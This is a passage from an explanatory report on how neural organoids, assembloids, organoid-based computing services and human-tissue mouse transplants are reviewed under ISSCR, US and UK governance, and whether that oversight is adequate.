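The guidelines also distinguish sharply between adding human cells to animals before birth and after it. Kaganovsky and colleagues added human organoids to newborn mice, so their experiment did not fall into Category 2. If they had added human stem cells to mouse embryos and let the embryos develop in a womb, specialised review would have been compulsory.

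The distinction makes sense because cells that enter an embryo can spread through the whole body. But it has little to do with how much of the animal's brain ends up human. A mouse with a few stray human neurons from cells added at the embryo stage would need more review than one whose cortex is over 90 per cent human tissue.

### What has changed since 2021

The ISSCR's August 2025 update revised only the section on embryo models, so the passages on organoids and transplants date from 2021 (ISSCR, 2025). The exemption for organoids is therefore older than DishBrain, the pain-pathway assembloid and both of Pașca's main transplant experiments.

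The update shows that the ISSCR can revise one section without reopening the whole document. The society said it intends to keep making targeted updates (ISSCR, 2025). Organoids would be an obvious next subject, though some people at Asilomar doubted that the society has the right expertise to judge questions about sentience.

### University committees and the National Academies

At a US university, up to three committees may review a project. An Institutional Review Board protects people who take part in research, including those who donate cells. An Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee reviews experiments on animals. Some universities also have a stem cell research oversight committee, which reviews the ethics of stem cell projects and often applies the ISSCR's categories.

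An organoid is neither a research participant nor an animal. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, Greely concludes that no regulatory setup is "looking at the organoids as organoids." Stem cell committees come closest, but not every university has one, and the ISSCR's guidelines don't require them to review organoids in a dish.

In 2021, a US National Academies committee considered whether this arrangement was good enough. It thought organoids were extremely unlikely to have anything recognisable as consciousness or pain in the foreseeable future. It gave them the same moral standing as other human neural tissue in culture, but wanted scientists to revisit the question regularly as organoids became more complex. *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* (Heidt) summarises the committee's report as suggesting that current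 oversight is sufficient.

That conclusion was reasonable for the organoids of 2021. But the Academies write such reports only when somebody funds them, and participants at Asilomar pointed out that they may never write another on organoids. University committees are poorly placed to revisit it because they review one project at a time. There is no central register, so nobody knows how much neural organoid research is going on.

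### The call in *Science* and the Asilomar conference

In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid* (6 November 2025), Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues called for a permanent international process to follow the field. It would collect and share information about organoids, assembloids and transplants, encourage discussion among researchers and the public, and offer guidance when necessary. An existing or new organisation could run it.

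The call has 17 authors, including people with quite different interests in the subject. Pașca and Arlotta run organoid laboratories, Melloni studies consciousness, and Farahany and Greely are legal scholars. Another author, Insoo Hyun, chaired the subcommittee on organoids and chimeras for the ISSCR's 2021 guidelines. His support suggests that someone can want continuous oversight and still think the existing guidelines were right when the society wrote them.

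Four days later, about 70 people met at Asilomar to discuss how such a process might work. Seven working groups developed different plans, and the participants did not choose among them. They agreed that the process should be international, include patients and their advocates, and place little burden on researchers. It would monitor new research, write practical guidance, and train and advise local committees.

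The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute recommends starting with a two- to three-year project to draft guidelines on the welfare of animals with transplants, donor consent, research that could help make weapons, communication with the public, and the move from research to treatment. The project would also set up the monitoring and design a permanent organisation. The plan depends on money that nobody had promised when the report came out in September 2026. The Dana Foundation warns in its shorter version of the report (2026) that the momentum from the conference will fade without committed funding.

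Those five subjects do not include the possible sentience of organoids. Participants suggested "review triggers", meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethics review compulsory. They also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that are probably sentient. But the report leaves the choice of thresholds to a parallel academic discussion, which is not supposed to delay the guidelines.

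This is understandable, because animal welfare and consent are already problems, while organoid sentience may never become one. But it could also leave the first guidelines without criteria for when an assembloid needs more review.

### The UK report and the new alliance

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concludes that present organoids lack the biological complexity associated with sentience and that a new law would be premature. It instead wants regulators, funders, tissue banks, journal editors and scientists to write best-practice guidance together. The guidance would define sentience for this purpose and identify features of the tissue, or steps in an experiment, that might indicate it. Finding one of these features would lead to closer ethical scrutiny but would not automatically stop the research.

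The report makes nine recommendations in all. Several others would also change who knows about the research or reviews it:

- Universities and companies should log every neural organoid project with their own research governance teams.
- Biobanks, funders, regulators and institutions should work out how to collect this information nationally.
- The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance on human material in animals, which relies on a 2011 report and does not cover organoid transplants.
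- Tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad if the planned use would be illegal in the UK or fall short of its ethical standards.
- The government should prepare ways to regulate new biotechnologies by law, in case organoids or something similar come to need it.

On 29 October 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced that it would convene and lead an alliance to write the recommended guidance (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). Members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority, the British Neuroscience Association and the Home Office unit that licenses animal research. The guidance is likely to cover consent, animal welfare and the meaning of sentience, and the alliance will also consider organoids combined with animals or computers.

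The guidance will not be law, but it may have more effect than that suggests because the alliance includes regulators and funders, who can ask applicants whether they have followed it.

### An organoid in a university dish

When a US university laboratory grows a cortical organoid from a volunteer's skin cells, the Institutional Review Board checks how the scientists recruit the volunteer and what the consent form explains. If the laboratory uses cells from a bank, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) asks that the work be consistent with the donor's original consent. A stem cell committee, if the university has one, may check where the cells came from and confirm that the project is exempt.

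Unless the university has stricter rules, the scientists can then keep the organoid for years, stimulate it, or fuse it with thalamic tissue without further ethics review. They could even add something like a working brainstem, which would make the organoid a sentience candidate under Birch's brainstem rule, and the ISSCR's categories would not require them to tell anyone.

The UK's position is similar. The Health Research Authority (2026) says that neural organoid research is within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. This clearly covers a volunteer's tissue donation, but under the Human Tissue Act, an organoid grown outside the body does not count as the donor's tissue.

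### A rented neuron chip

A software company could rent organoids from FinalSpark or time on a CL1 without meeting a donor or handling an animal, so its experiment would not normally come before either kind of committee. The company may have no ethics committee itself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that FinalSpark's customers do not have to disclose what they plan to do with the organoids.

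The supplier needs properly donated cells, but consent forms are often broad. People at Asilomar thought some donors who support medical research might object to their cells becoming part of a computer. A donor who finds out later may be unable to withdraw, because cells already turned into a stem cell line are hard to recall.

Nobody has to review the stimulation itself. A customer could deliver random pulses for months, or try to train the tissue with stimulation that works like punishment. This is probably harmless in a flat culture, which is a poor candidate for sentience. It would matter more if the service offered assembloids with sensory and arousal systems, and a supplier could start offering them without its customers needing new approval.

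The current proposals would only partly close this gap. A British company that followed the Nuffield Council's advice would log its project, but a customer elsewhere would not have to, even when using the same machine. Journals could require proof of ethics review, as some people at Asilomar suggested, but a company developing a product may never publish a paper.

### A xenocortical mouse

The xenocortical mouse gets by far the most review. At an American university, the animal committee has to approve the surgery, the pain relief and the conditions for ending the experiment. The ISSCR says the committee should also consult a stem cell expert. Kaganovsky and colleagues also had their external ethics board.

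In Great Britain, the project would need its three licences. An expert body might also need to scrutinise it, because the 2011 guidance recommends this for research that may make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way. The guidance does not define "human-like", so it is unclear whether a graft without layers would count.

In the United States, protection for research mice depends partly on funding. The Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research, and the requirement for committee approval comes mainly from a Public Health Service policy that institutions accept in return for federal money. A company without such money could make the same mice with no federal requirement for committee approval.

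The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute reports that animal committees judge whether a procedure causes acceptable suffering on the assumption that the animals' basic capacities stay the same. A large graft of human tissue might change a mouse's capacities, but nobody is required to ask whether it has, or whether the tissue could have experiences separate from the mouse's.

| | Organoid at a university | Rented neuron chip | Xenocortical mouse |
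|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's consent | Review board, or the bank that supplied the cells | Depends on the supplier and where it got the cells | Review board, or the bank that supplied the cells |
| Animal's welfare | No animal | No animal | Animal committee, or the Home Office in Great Britain |
| Welfare of the human tissue | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, except as part of the mouse |
| What the researcher does to the tissue over time | Nobody, unless local rules are stricter | Nobody, unless the supplier chooses to check | Animal committee |

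### Whether current guidance is too lax

Greely told The Scientist that the field is moving at a "break-neck pace" without the legal and ethical guidelines it needs. The worked examples support him, because review depends mainly on where the cells came from and whether an animal is involved, and neither determines whether the tissue could feel anything.

The ISSCR exempts organoids because there is no evidence that they are conscious. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because there is no validated test for consciousness and the exemption means researchers don't have to look for it.

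The guidelines' exemption could be defended even without a test, because of how organoids are built. People at Asilomar thought present organoids unlikely to be sentient because they lack sense organs, a motor system, an internal environment to regulate, and connections between thalamus and cortex. This argument works well for an ordinary cortical organoid, but less well for the pain-pathway assembloid, which has sensory neurons as well as connected thalamic and cortical tissue. The assembloid still lacks the other features and is probably not sentient, but it shows that a list of missing features needs regular checking.

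More review could help, despite the objection that committees don't know what to look for either. They can't measure an organoid's experience, but they can find out whether a project includes a brainstem, sensory input or a plan to keep the tissue for five years, and ask whether simpler tissue would answer the same question. The ISSCR already expects committees to make that kind of judgement about embryo models.

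### Whether new rules would be premature

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives the fullest case against legislating now. It argues that present organoids do not need legal protection and may never become complex enough to need it. Laws are slow to pass and hard to change, so a law about today's organoids could soon be out of date. It might also fail to cover a related technology that raises the same problem.

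Many people at the Asilomar conference were wary of fixed limits, even in guidance. Collins (2026), in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, reports a broad feeling that "bright lines" would put valuable treatments at risk while the science is changing fast. Patient advocates, who spoke of families living with conditions such as severe autism and Rett syndrome, did not want research to slow down.

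The Nuffield Council accepts that waiting also has risks. If an alarming experiment became public before any safeguards existed, politicians might hastily pass a law that also restricted harmless work. Scientists who want to avoid a ban therefore have their own reasons to want moderate rules early. But Pașca told Collins that the research community "cannot and should not" answer the ethical questions on its own.

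The objection that rules would be premature is convincing against a general ban or a detailed statute, but much weaker against asking laboratories to record their work and seek review if their tissue has certain features. Suppose a country has 500 organoid projects, ten of which have such features, and a full review takes 20 hours. Reviewing every project would take 10,000 hours. If laboratories instead spent 15 minutes on a form for each project, and committees reviewed only the ten, the total would be 325 hours.

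The savings depend on which features the form covers. If it covered only a working brainstem, it would miss tissue that might worry someone who thinks consciousness depends on the cortex. If it covered any spontaneous electrical activity, nearly every project would need a full review. The UK alliance will have to find something in between. Its members could do this without agreeing on a theory of consciousness, by using a short list of features that each matter under at least one respectable theory.

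Committees can more easily decide whether to review experiments that test theories of consciousness, because the proposals already state the researchers' aims. Someone who plans to build tissue that a leading theory counts as conscious can't also rely on an exemption for tissue that gives no cause for concern. A committee could require review for any project with that aim without first measuring anything in the tissue.
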